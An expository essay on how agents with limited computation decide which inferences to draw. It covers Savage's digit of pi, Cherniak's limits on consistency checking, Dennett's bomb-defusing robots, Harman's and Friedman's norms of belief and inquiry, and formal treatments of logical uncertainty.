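# How bounded agents decide what to reason about

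## Why limited computation forces a choice of inferences

A bounded agent has limited time, memory or computing power. Every person and every program running on a real machine is a bounded agent. Such an agent cannot draw all the conclusions that follow from what it already believes, so it reasons about some matters and not others, whether or not it thinks of this as a choice. What it reasons about affects what it comes to believe and what it does. The subject belongs to several fields, including epistemology (the theory of knowledge), decision theory, economics, artificial intelligence and cognitive science.

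Much of the formal work starts from the standard theory of rational choice, which leaves this problem out. The theory describes an agent by its credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and its utilities, which measure how much it values each possible outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will lead to that outcome. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility. For someone who cares only about money and values each dollar equally, a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads is worth 0.5 × $100 = $50, so they should buy it at $40 and turn it down at $60.

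### Savage's digit of π

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, who had done much to build this theory, described a problem for it in a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking quotes in a reply. Someone who has to bet on a digit far along in the decimal expansion of π can follow the theory fully only by working the digit out, even if that costs more than the bet could win. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking" or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox.

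Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10 and computing it would take $50 of machine time. A sensible person treats the ten possible digits as equally likely, names one, and expects to win $1 on average. Computing the digit could add at most $9 to that. But ten equal credences violate the laws of probability, which credences have to obey. Under those laws, every logical truth has probability 1 and no conclusion is less probable than a premise that entails it. The digit follows from the definition of π and ordinary arithmetic, and the person is certain of both, so their credence has to be 1 in the correct digit and 0 in each of the other nine.

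As Hacking remarks, the problem is entirely general. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of a textbook on decision theory, gives a more everyday example in which someone is offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anyone can say "181 and 457", and the correctness of that answer follows from simpler facts that nobody doubts, yet hardly anyone would win the money. Chess is another example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one player has a strategy that guarantees victory or both players can force a draw. Two players who met the theory's standard, and cared only about winning, would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

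The theory does not require anyone to calculate. It ranks acts but provides no method for finding the best one. An exercise in *Bounded Rationality* shows how odd this is. An agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down, compute the expected utility of each turn and then take the better one. If left is worth 5, right is worth 3 and computing reduces utility by 1, then sitting down is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and the agent does better to turn left at once. The same holds for any other numbers as long as computing reduces utility, because the agent's credences and utilities already determine which turn is better. Thinking can therefore only make such an agent worse off. Savage's bettor is different, because a real person can reliably name the right digit only by working it out or getting it from someone who has.

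### Logical omniscience

Logical omniscience is the idealized assumption that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Real agents fall short of this and have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that reasoning alone could settle. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls logical omniscience "rather core to classical Bayesian rationality", the approach that represents beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence.

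That approach explains observation well. When an agent observes something, it gets new information from the world and rules out some of the ways the world might have been. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a pair of scales on which each possible world is a weight and an observation removes some of the weights. Inference works on information the agent already has, and they compare it to a tree that grows from a seed of axioms and never finishes growing. Savage's bettor, for example, already has the definition that determines the digit and lacks only the steps to derive the digit from it.

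Logical uncertainty matters outside mathematics too, because learning from observation depends on inference. To judge how strongly a wet afternoon supports a theory of the weather, for example, an agent has to derive how probable the theory made a wet afternoon. As MIRI puts it, an agent that does not know a belief's consequences does not know how much credit to give the belief for its predictions. An agent could even know the true laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe and still be unsure of most of what they imply.

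### How many consequences a belief has

In *Minimal Rationality*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1981) used the term "finitary predicament" for the human situation of having fixed limits on cognitive capacities and time. A single belief, however, has infinitely many consequences. A sentence p entails p & p, then (p & p) & p, and so on. It also entails "p or q" for any q, so "it is raining" entails "it is raining or Napoleon was Spanish". Every valid sentence of the language is a consequence of p too, whatever it is about. Nearly all of these consequences are too long for anyone to state in a lifetime, because a language with a finite alphabet has only finitely many sentences that are short enough. Cherniak writes that a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe would be limited just as surely.

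Almost none of these conclusions would be useful, but a few matter a great deal. Cherniak imagines someone who lives below a dam and believes both that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. Concluding that the dam will break takes one easy step, and a person who never took such steps could not act on beliefs at all. An agent that spent its life deriving p & p and its successors would make no errors in reasoning, but it would drown because it never inferred that the dam would break.

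An agent might give up on the infinite set and check only that its beliefs do not contradict one another. If the beliefs are built from simple propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "if", it can do this mechanically with a truth table, which lists every way of assigning true or false to the propositions, one assignment per line. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes all of them true. Each additional independent proposition doubles the number of lines, so a table for n propositions has 2ⁿ lines.

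A calculation in Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) shows how quickly truth tables become too large to check. Cherniak supposes an ideal computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross the diameter of a proton, and lets it run for twenty billion years, then the estimated age of the universe. It could not finish the table for a belief system with only 138 logically independent propositions. If a proton is 10⁻¹⁵ meters across, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer has time for roughly 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines. A table for 137 propositions has 1.7 × 10⁴¹ lines and just fits, but a table for 138 has 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Present estimates put the age of the universe nearer fourteen billion years, which lowers the limit by one proposition, and a machine a million times faster would raise it by twenty.

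The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes the calculation as a count of the pairs of beliefs one would have to compare, and uses 140 beliefs instead of 138. That cannot be right, because 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, which a patient person could check. Checking every pair would also not be enough to rule out a contradiction. The beliefs p, "if p then q" and "not q" are inconsistent together, although any two of them are compatible. A contradiction can involve any number of beliefs, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially as beliefs are added.

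The calculation shows the limits of truth tables, a crude method, more than the limits of consistency checking in general. Better procedures skip most of the lines and can often check far larger sets, though they too run out of time on some sets. But a procedure that skips lines has some way of selecting which ones to examine. The storage an agent needs can also double with each added proposition. According to *Bounded Rationality*, an agent with credences about just 50 independent propositions, and no shortcuts for representing them, would need a separate number for each of 2⁵⁰ combinations, or more than a quadrillion numbers.

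### Dennett's three robots

An agent that can draw only some inferences should draw the relevant ones, but this is hard to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses a fable in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) to show why.

A robot named R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and plans to pull the wagon out. It gets the battery out before the explosion, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew where the bomb was but had not inferred that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb along.

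The designers decide that their next robot must work out the side effects of its actions as well as the intended effects. They put this robot, R1D1, in the same predicament, and it too thinks of pulling out the wagon. It starts to deduce what the plan would do. The bomb goes off when R1D1 has just proved that the plan will not change the color of the walls and is starting to prove that the wheels will make more revolutions than the wagon has wheels.

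So the designers develop a method for tagging implications as relevant or irrelevant, and build R2D1 to ignore the irrelevant ones. They find it sitting outside the room while the bomb ticks. When they shout at it to do something, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant and putting each on a list of things to ignore. It is still doing this when the bomb goes off again.

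R2D1 fails because sorting relevant implications from irrelevant ones is itself reasoning, which takes time. A robot that sorts implications one by one has as many to get through as one that deduces them one by one. Dennett quotes the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky making a version of this point. In a system that reasons by deduction from axioms, every new axiom permits more theorems and removes none, so axioms about relevance leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add statements about their irrelevance. The designers need a system that, in Dennett's words, "genuinely ignores most of what it knows".

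Better knowledge of the world would not save the robots either. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every detectable effect of its actions, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.5 that the door opens outward, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. R1D1 still has to find the last figure, the one that matters, among all the others before the bomb explodes.

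The fable is a thought experiment about machines that store knowledge as sentences and deduce further sentences from them, but researchers encountered a related problem in practice. When they described actions in formal logic, they had to state what each action leaves unchanged, for instance that moving a thing does not alter its color. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra axioms. They named this difficulty the frame problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, this technical version is now more or less solved. Programs can also avoid R1D1's fate with a strategy that takes little computation, which the encyclopedia calls the "sleeping dog" strategy. They update the facts that an action directly changes and leave all the others as they were. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard then revises only its beliefs about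 the cup and the cupboard. If a spoon is in the cup, the robot loses track of it, which is a smaller version of R1's mistake.

The designers also can't list the relevant facts in advance, because relevance depends on the robot's task. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, what matters for making tea is that it can now fill the cup, while what matters for cleaning the cupboard is that the shelf is now bare where the cup stood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this wider problem of relevance as still open, at least for those who think the mind draws inferences from stored sentences.

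### Two levels and three choices

R2D1's trouble is easier to describe if we distinguish two levels of reasoning. Object-level reasoning is about the problem itself, here the wagon, the battery and the bomb. Metalevel reasoning, or metareasoning, is about which reasoning to do, including whether to stop and act. R1D1 reasons only at the object level, while R2D1 spends nearly all its time at the metalevel. A computation is any step of reasoning, considered as an act that uses time or other resources and may change the agent's credences. Some working systems have both levels. *Bounded Rationality* mentions programs in which a "meta-decision process" sets how precisely to calculate, using more effort when more is at stake.

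An agent that reasons under a limit has three things to settle. One is which question to take up. A chess player with two minutes left can ask whether the king is in danger or whether the opponent's knight can be captured, but may not have time for both. The robot R1 went wrong here because it never asked what else would happen if it pulled the wagon out. Cherniak calls this choice of question the selection of deductive tasks, and takes it to be mostly nonconscious in people.

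Once the player has settled on the knight, they must still choose which step to take next. Considering the opponent's replies in a good order can bring the answer within reach in seconds. In a mathematical proof, the corresponding skill is spotting a useful lemma, an intermediate result that makes the rest easier. R1D1 asked a reasonable question about the consequences of its plan but chose a poor first step, which was to check whether the plan would change the color of the walls.

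The remaining choice is when to stop reasoning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem", and R1D1 and R2D1 were both destroyed because they didn't stop in time. Thinking longer may turn up a better action, but it takes time the agent could use for something else. Cherniak notes that even the effort of picking good questions has diminishing returns, and that some of the other things an agent could do will only help if it does them now.

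These choices depend on one another. Whether the knight is worth a minute of a chess player's thought depends on how hard the question is, and the player may have to start on it to find out. Cherniak observes that deduction in general works the same way, because choosing a sensible question already takes some ability to deduce, and carrying out a long deduction takes some skill at choosing questions along the way. People can't reason their way to every such choice, because that reasoning would require further choices, without end. Cherniak leaves much of the choosing to habits of thought that people learn or inherit.

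## Which consequences of one's beliefs one ought to draw

People could easily draw many conclusions from their beliefs, but they draw almost none of them. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to draw a conclusion is ever a fault in what a person believes, or only a poor use of their time. They discuss this in terms of norms, which are rules about what someone ought to do or may do. Epistemic norms are norms for belief and knowledge.

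The most demanding candidate is logical closure, the norm that one ought to believe everything one's beliefs entail, which turns logical omniscience from an idealization into a duty. No bounded agent can fulfill this norm, but that may not refute it. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that some standards for belief lie beyond normal human limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a mother who can't bring herself to weigh disturbing evidence that her son committed a crime. On Feldman and Conee's view, she still ought to believe that he is guilty, because her evidence supports it. A defender of closure could say the same about theorems that people are unable to derive, and treat closure as an ideal that people should approach as nearly as they can.

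### Harman and clutter

The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, thought that even trying to draw every consequence of one's beliefs would be irrational. Logic is about which claims follow from which, while reasoning is a way of changing one's beliefs, and sometimes the right change is to drop one. Suppose someone believes that the bakery is open all day on weekdays and that today is a weekday, and then finds the door locked at noon. The two beliefs entail that the bakery is open, but it is sensible to give one of them up.

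Harman's other reason is that there may be no point in adding even an acceptable conclusion to one's beliefs. The mind is finite, and a person who stored as many consequences as possible would waste time and have no room for anything else. In *Change in View* (1986), Harman made this into the principle of clutter avoidance, that one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities. Feldman (1989), in a review of the book, lists a companion principle, the interest condition, that one should add a belief only if one is interested in whether it is true. If Harman is right, closure isn't even a good ideal, because someone who moved toward it by deriving consequences such as p & p would be managing their beliefs worse than before.

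These principles cover only explicit beliefs, the ones a person has stored. Harman allows that people also believe a great deal implicitly. Most readers have never thought about whether 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, but their explicit beliefs obviously imply it, so in a sense they already believe it and the sums that follow. Implicit beliefs take up no memory. According to *Change in View*, they also come in degrees, depending on how easily and automatically the person could infer them.

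A defender of closure might say only that one ought to believe the obvious consequences of one's beliefs. Harman replied that any proof can be broken into obvious steps, so a duty to believe every obvious consequence becomes a duty to believe every consequence. Feldman found a gap in this argument. Suppose P obviously implies Q and Q obviously implies R, but seeing that P implies R takes some thought. A person who believes P ought to believe Q. But the norm applies to what people believe, not to what they ought to believe, so it does not require this person to believe R until they believe Q.

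Feldman is right about the logic, but the weaker norm is still too demanding. As soon as the person accepts Q, they ought to believe R, so nobody could ever finish complying. And p & p is about as obvious a consequence of p as there could be, so the objection from clutter also applies to the weaker norm.

Some of Harman's other arguments are less secure. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, criticizes the book for repeatedly finding one method of revising beliefs too hard and concluding that its rival must be the rational one. That step is risky, since the easier method may also be bad. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to clutter avoidance, because deriving p & p is easy but useless. Feldman's complaint that Harman never makes clear what goal the principles serve is harder to answer. If an employer rewarded people for holding trivial beliefs, collecting them might be prudent,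 and it is unclear whether Harman's "ought" covers that sort of prudence.

In place of closure, Harman proposes that when one's beliefs immediately imply a claim, this "can be a reason" to believe it. Other reasons can outweigh this one, so on this view failing to draw an easy inference is not in itself a fault.

### How much inference rationality requires

Cherniak looked for a minimum between perfect rationality and none at all. His minimal inference condition is that a rational agent must draw some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that appear to serve its aims. The person who lives below the dam must be able to infer that it will break, but need not infer p & p from p. There has to be a minimum because we use an agent's beliefs to predict its behavior, and we couldn't do that if they never led it to any further belief or action.

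Some philosophers have doubted that an agent can miss easy inferences and still have beliefs. Suppose Albert believes p, believes that p entails q, and believes that q is false. Dennett and Donald Davidson objected that no possible world fits all three beliefs, so it is hard to say what Albert takes the world to be like. Cherniak answered that particular lapses don't make someone unintelligible if they are rational enough overall. This seems right, since we have no trouble understanding a friend who has accepted two appointments for the same hour.

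Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that conditions like Cherniak's are too weak. Cherniak's consistency condition says that a rational agent would sometimes remove some of the contradictions in its beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent could meet this condition by removing only a few contradictions, and only on one day of the week.

Cherniak could ask for more by using what he called a theory of feasible inferences, which ranks inferences by how hard they are for a given kind of agent. The easier an inference is, the more we can expect the agent to draw it when it would be useful. For most people, the inference about the dam is easy. Deriving Pythagoras's theorem from Euclid's axioms is much harder, and a person can fail to do it without being any less rational. Both inferences are valid, so the ranking comes from psychology, not logic, and might differ for other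 kinds of agent. Cherniak held that for any particular inference, there could be a rational agent unable to make it, but that every rational agent must be able to make some inferences.

Feasibility also depends on memory. In one of Cherniak's examples, a man holds a lit match near the opening of a gasoline tank to see whether it is empty. He knows that flames ignite gasoline and that the match is burning, and he doesn't want to die. Inferring the danger would be trivial if he had both beliefs in mind at once, but he hasn't recalled the one about gasoline. He has clearly made a mistake, but it is less clear whether the fault is in his beliefs or his attention, and the recent debate is largely about how to tell these apart.

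### Counting windows

Harman argued against a duty to believe. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues against a much milder principle, that one is permitted to believe whatever one's evidence supports. Friedman calls the norms of inquiry "zetetic", from a Greek verb for seeking.

Friedman imagines that she is in the window business and has to find out by the end of the day how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts for an hour. During that hour she could learn a great deal about the people going past. She could also draw conclusions from what she already knows, such as whether she has jogged more than ten thousand miles in her life, or what time it is in Shanghai. But if she does much of this, she will lose count. Her argument has four premises:

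1. Someone who wants to work out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to working it out.
2. To count the windows in time, Friedman has to concentrate, and beyond a certain point she can't do that while drawing unrelated conclusions.
3. If someone ought to do one thing, they may not do another that is incompatible with it.
4. Someone who has excellent evidence for a claim may believe it.

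If a woman's memories of jogging, added up, are excellent evidence that she has jogged more than ten thousand miles, she is permitted to conclude that she has. But suppose she is spending an hour counting something, and doing the sum would make her lose count. Then she is not permitted to draw the conclusion during that hour, so the same judgment is both permissible and impermissible.

This is a contradiction only if both verdicts come from the same set of norms, and Friedman thinks they do. The requirement to take the means to an answer is a norm for getting from ignorance to knowledge, and she sees no good reason to deny that such a norm is epistemic. She thinks it would be strange if epistemology covered the moment when someone forms a belief but not the work that led up to it.

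The clash is worse for anyone who thinks people ought to believe what their evidence supports. Friedman would then have a duty to count and a duty to take in everything else, and she couldn't fulfill both. Calling the second duty an ideal doesn't help either. If she spent the hour learning all she could about the crowd and never counted a window, she would come very close to that ideal but fail completely at what she came to do.

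Friedman prefers to give up the blanket permission, so that a person is sometimes not permitted to form a belief even though it is well supported. Suppose a diner who should be working out a share of the bill listens to the next table instead, and learns that somebody there had twenty-eight people over for Thanksgiving. The diner now knows this. Epistemologists usually hold that a person is justified in believing what they know, and that if a belief is justified, it was permissible to form it. On Friedman's view the diner should not have formed the belief, so she admits that she has to reject at least one of these principles.

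### Junk beliefs

Friedman might badly want to know what time it is in Shanghai but be unable to work it out while counting, so the conclusions she ignores while counting need not be clutter. She had made a separate argument from clutter in *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology* (2018), which *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) sets out and criticizes. A subject is junk for a person at a given time if having beliefs about it would serve none of their interests. Friedman's version of clutter avoidance is that people must not believe junk. If that is right, excellent evidence is never enough to make a belief permissible, because the person must also have some interest in the matter.

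Balcerak Jackson and colleagues offer a counterexample. You believe on good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbor will take an umbrella to work. Nothing you care about depends on whether your neighbor takes one, but the question crosses your mind while you are walking the dog, and the answer is obvious. It is very hard to believe that you must not accept it.

A defender of Friedman could reply that anyone who asks a question is interested in it, so a belief about the umbrella is no longer junk. But this makes the principle almost empty. If wondering about something is enough to count as an interest, the prohibition lapses whenever a question comes up, and a person's practical aims no longer affect what they may believe.

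Balcerak Jackson and colleagues propose applying the norm earlier, to the questions a person asks or considers. A person ought not to ask or consider junk questions, but once they have asked one, they may answer it as the evidence supports. Reading, listening and remembering also leave people with useless information, and there is nothing wrong with keeping it. In another of their examples, somebody has hidden directions to a large sum of money in a book of bird trivia, and you have to read the book carefully to find them. You will pick up some useless facts about birds along the way. You make a mistake only if you stop to wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers.

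This fits how thinking uses time. If Friedman stops counting to judge whether more people are leaving the station than entering it, she spends most of that time asking the question, looking at the doors and watching the crowd, so she has already lost count by the time she forms the belief. But the norm doesn't cover every distraction. If she breaks off to work out something she does want to know, she is asking a good question at a bad time, and Balcerak Jackson and colleagues leave that mistake to other norms.

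### Replies to the argument about windows

An obvious reply to Friedman is that a permission is not a duty, so the person counting can leave it unused and keep counting without violating any norm of belief. Some philosophers, including Mark Nelson, hold that there are no duties to believe, which would remove the conflict between two duties. Friedman grants that counting breaks no permission, but objects that a single set of norms shouldn't both allow and forbid the same judgment. That objection is fair for a single set, but permissions and prohibitions from different sources often coexist. For example, the law lets people eat the last slice of cake even when a promise to save it for someone forbids it.

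Much therefore depends on whether norms of inquiry and norms of belief are the same kind of norm. David Thorstad argues in *Inquiry and the epistemic* that they answer different kinds of normative question. *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* defends the view that norms of inquiry are practical and not distinctively epistemic. Friedman responds by asking what gives norms of belief their authority, if not their usefulness to people trying to find things out. She adds that if norms of inquiry are practical, then practical norms regularly forbid beliefs that the evidence supports, and so have a good deal of power over belief.

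This second point is less worrying than it sounds. Someone who reads a neighbor's private letter does something wrong, but may form beliefs that the letter fully supports. We can criticize the reading without criticizing the beliefs, and the same is true of the eavesdropping diner. Friedman's question about authority is harder, and a critic who separates the two kinds of norm still has to answer it. In *Evaluative Epistemic Norms*, a recent talk at the University of California, Irvine, Cao proposes a compromise with two sets of norms for belief, one for evaluating beliefs and one for guiding inquiry. Cao agrees with Friedman that the norms for guiding inquiry need significant revision.

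Other critics focus on the requirement to take the means to an answer. Perhaps it requires only that one either take the means or stop wanting the answer. Friedman could then stop counting and watch the crowd without doing anything wrong. But she has a deadline and good reason to want the number, and people in that position can't get out of the requirement just by losing interest. *On instrumental zetetic normativity*, forthcoming in *Philosophical Topics*, also disputes her view of this requirement and offers a different account of reasons to inquire.

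Mona Simion, in a book on resistance to evidence, still locates the fault in belief. She treats such resistance as a malfunction of the believer when the evidence is easily available. This is plausible for someone who has seen proof that a friend is a thief and won't draw the conclusion. It is much less plausible for Friedman counting outside the station, so a duty to take up easily available evidence would have to exclude what she could learn only by losing count.

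The friend of the thief is considering a question and refuses the answer, while Friedman has kept the other questions out of mind. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues accept a duty that fits this difference, writing that someone who asks whether a claim is true ought to answer in the way that logic supports. On their account, Cherniak's man with the match made his mistake before forming a belief, because he never asked whether the gasoline would catch fire. If he had asked, seen that his beliefs implied an explosion, and neither accepted this nor given up one of those beliefs, the fault would have been in what he believed.

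## Being uncertain about the result of one's own reasoning

Whether a question is worth thinking about depends partly on what the answer might be. If Cherniak's man with the match were certain that the gasoline tank was safe, he would see no point in working out whether it might explode, but if he gave an explosion one chance in a hundred, he would have an excellent reason to stop and think. An agent that weighs an inference before making it therefore needs credences about its possible results. As Savage's example of the digit of π showed, standard probability theory doesn't allow such credences, because it requires certainty about every logical truth.

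### Where the obstacle comes from

The theory starts from a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be, and the agent divides a total probability of 1 among them. A claim's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which it is true. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, apply this to the sixth decimal digit of π, which is 2. The digit is 2 in every state, whether or not it rains tomorrow, so the claim that it is 2 has probability 1 however the agent divides the total. The agent cannot give any probability to 7, because there is no state in which the digit is 7.

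The statistician Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability with an argument about betting. A bookie whose credences violate the laws will accept a set of bets that loses money in every state. If the digit is 2 but the bookie's credence in that is only 0.1, they will sell a ticket for ten cents that pays $1 if the digit is 2, and they are certain to lose ninety cents. But this argument is weaker for mathematics than for horse races. Anyone can catch a bookie with inconsistent odds on horses by adding up the odds, whereas a gambler has to know the digit to exploit the bookie's price for it, so a bookie who loses to that gambler may be ignorant without being irrational.

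Uncertainty about mathematics also affects ordinary bets. Seidenfeld and colleagues imagine a statistician who knows π to only five decimal places. She can bet that a point picked at random inside a circle falls inside a square whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 2/π, which she can work out is about 0.6366, but she can't tell whether 63.662 cents is a good price for a ticket that pays a dollar if she is right. She doesn't know exactly what her own credence should be, even though the bet is about a random point rather than mathematics.

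One could simply drop the laws for logical truths. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, object that this would permit too much, since a person could then be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. It is tempting to keep the laws for obvious entailments and waive them for difficult ones. But Elga and Rayo show that a single set of credences can't work this way. To respect the entailment from A to B is to have no more credence in A than in B. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. An agent who respects every step has

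credence(A₁) ≤ credence(A₂) ≤ … ≤ credence(Aₙ),

and so also respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, however hard it is to see. Many long proofs are chains of this kind.

This is Harman's argument about obvious steps, applied to credences. Feldman's reply, that each step becomes a duty only after the previous one is taken, doesn't help here, because an agent with a credence in every sentence has all those credences at once.

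### Hacking's reply to Savage

In his 1967 reply to Savage, Hacking weakened the standard of coherence by replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. A claim remains possible for someone until they recognize that it is false, even if logic alone rules it out. Their credences have to fit only the logical facts they have recognized. Savage's bettor knows that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, so the ten credences must add up to 1, but the bettor need not give the right digit a credence of 1. Calculating the digit is then like doing an experiment, since it takes effort, it could come out in several ways, and the bettor revises their credences when they see the result.

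Hacking's example is a scientist whose model may be too complicated to solve exactly. Scientists in this position often use a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by running a random simulation many times and averaging the results. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, turned the example into a numerical decision problem. The scientist must tell the local authorities whether to expect ice on the roads, and begins with a credence of 0.5 that there will be. Predicting ice is worth 15 if there is ice and −20 if there isn't. Predicting no ice is worth 10 if there is no ice and −25 if there is. Without calculating anything from the model, the scientist does best to predict ice, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.5.

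Running a simulation lowers the payoff by 2.5. The simulation is equally likely to support predicting ice or no ice, and the prediction it supports has a 0.75 probability of being right. If it supports ice, the expected payoff from predicting ice is 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 20 = 6.25. If it supports no ice, the expected payoff from predicting no ice is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 25 = 1.25. The average is 3.75, or 1.25 after subtracting 2.5 for the simulation.

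An exact calculation also costs 2.5 and is more likely to be right, with probability 0.9, but the scientist has only a 0.4 credence that it will finish. The scientist can find out beforehand whether it will finish, for a further cost of 1.

| What the scientist does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Predict ice at once | −2.5 |
| Attempt the exact calculation | −0.4 |
| Run the simulation | 1.25 |
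| Check whether the exact calculation will finish, then run it if so and simulate if not | 2.35 |

Icard prints −1.125 as the figure for the simulation, but this is an arithmetical error that makes the simulation look worse than attempting the exact calculation. Checking first is the best plan whether one uses the printed figure or the correct one.

The plan makes sense only because the scientist's credence is 0.4. Whether the exact calculation will finish is a mathematical fact about the model, so a logically omniscient scientist would have a credence of 0 or 1 and no reason to check. Hacking's weaker standard allows a credence of 0.4, and the plan then follows from ordinary decision theory.

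Seidenfeld and colleagues ask how much of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent credences remains under Hacking's proposal. If a contradiction counts as possible until someone notices it, a person can make almost any credences coherent by not looking at them closely. Hacking's standard still rules out ignoring logical facts one has recognized, but it doesn't require recognizing any.

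### Credences that change through thought

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a credence that can change through thought alone, without new observations. Icard illustrates the idea with a driver choosing between two highways. If the driver had to choose at once, they would choose more or less at random. Given a minute, they could estimate the traffic from past trips at that hour and try to remember whether there is construction on either road. This information is already in the driver's memory, but it doesn't affect the choice until they think about it. They can also tell that thinking about traffic is likely to be more useful than thinking about construction before they know what they will conclude.

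Icard requires that an agent's present credence equal the average of the credences it might have after a computation, weighted by how likely it thinks each of them is. An agent can meet this condition without knowing the result of any computation. The scientist meets it because the simulation will leave them with a credence in ice of either 0.75 or 0.25, with equal probability, and the average is their present credence of 0.5. If the average were 0.6, the scientist would be expecting to become more confident of ice and should be more confident already.

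Good also invented the Statistician's Stooge, a character who keeps information from the statistician. Seidenfeld and colleagues use him to show how someone might learn a digit of π without breaking the usual laws. The Stooge picks random points in a circle and reports only how many fall inside a certain region. He doesn't mention that the region is the square from the earlier bet, so the statistician can treat the proportion as an ordinary unknown quantity and begin with her credence spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 10¹⁶ points, the proportion is 0.63661977236, and she is more than 99.9 percent sure that the true value lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that the true value is 2/π, so he can convert her interval into a range for π, from about 3.1415920 to 3.1415930. He tells her that by her own credences the sixth decimal of π is almost certainly 2.

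The method works only because the statistician doesn't know what she is estimating. If the Stooge told her about the square, she would have enough information to deduce the exact value, and the usual laws would require her to be certain of it. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that to tell the Stooge what to put in place of π, she would have to state precisely what she knows and doesn't know about π, and it is unclear how she could do that.

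### Impossible states

Another approach is to add the missing states. According to Icard, writers often cite Hacking's paper as the first to suggest this. The economist Barton Lipman worked out a version in detail in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999). He imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. Suppose the digit isn't 1. In the standard theory, the box then contains $200 in every state, so a rational person who knows the rule always takes it. Someone who takes the $100 evidently thinks the box might be empty. Lipman represents this by adding a logically impossible state in which the box is empty, and the person gives that state some probability.

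Adding every impossible state from the start would violate Savage's assumption that people have sensible preferences about what to do on learning that the true state lies in any given set. For example, nobody has sensible preferences about what to do on learning that envelope a contains $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a.

Lipman therefore adds only the impossible states needed to explain a person's choices. He starts with what the person would choose after receiving different pieces of information. Suppose someone takes the box when told that it contains $200, but takes the $100 when told the rule about √2. The two pieces of information are logically equivalent, given the true digit, but this person doesn't treat them that way. So Lipman adds a state in which the rule is true and the box doesn't contain $200. He proves that, under fairly weak conditions, one can choose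 the extra states, probabilities and utilities so that the person always maximizes expected utility. More than one set of extra states may fit the same choices.

In Lipman's theory, only information from outside narrows the set of states. The theory starts from the choices a person makes after finishing whatever thinking they do, so it doesn't describe computation eliminating impossible states the way observation eliminates ordinary ones. For example, it doesn't describe someone calculating the 10,000th digit, finding that it is 7, and dropping every state in which it is anything else.

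One of Lipman's conditions excludes an agent with a fixed amount of time for reasoning. The condition requires that if learning A lets the agent deduce B, and learning B lets it deduce C, then learning A must let it deduce C. An agent with time for only one step of deduction violates this, because after learning A it deduces B and stops before reaching C. Lipman's theory can therefore describe someone who misses some logical consequences, but not someone who misses them because time runs out in this way.

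### Different credences for different occasions

The proof that nobody can respect only the obvious entailments assumes that the agent has a single set of credences. Elga and Rayo drop this assumption. In their example, two people try to complete an English word that has four blanks followed by MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but one fills in the letters at once and the other gives up. The second person could use the word in an essay, and would say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT, but can't access that information when given only the blanks.

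Elga and Rayo represent such a person with a table. Each row describes a type of situation, such as working on the puzzle with or without the word "dreamt" in mind, and gives the credences that guide the person's choices in that situation. A rational person maximizes expected utility using the credences in the row for their current situation. The same kind of table would represent Cherniak's man with the match, since what he knows about gasoline doesn't guide him while he is looking into the tank.

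Logical competence then depends on the whole table. In each situation, the person must respect the obvious logical relations among the sentences they are attending to. No single row has to contain every link in a long proof, so the chain of inequalities never forms. When the person attends to new sentences, the logical relations among them become available, and the person updates every row on those relations.

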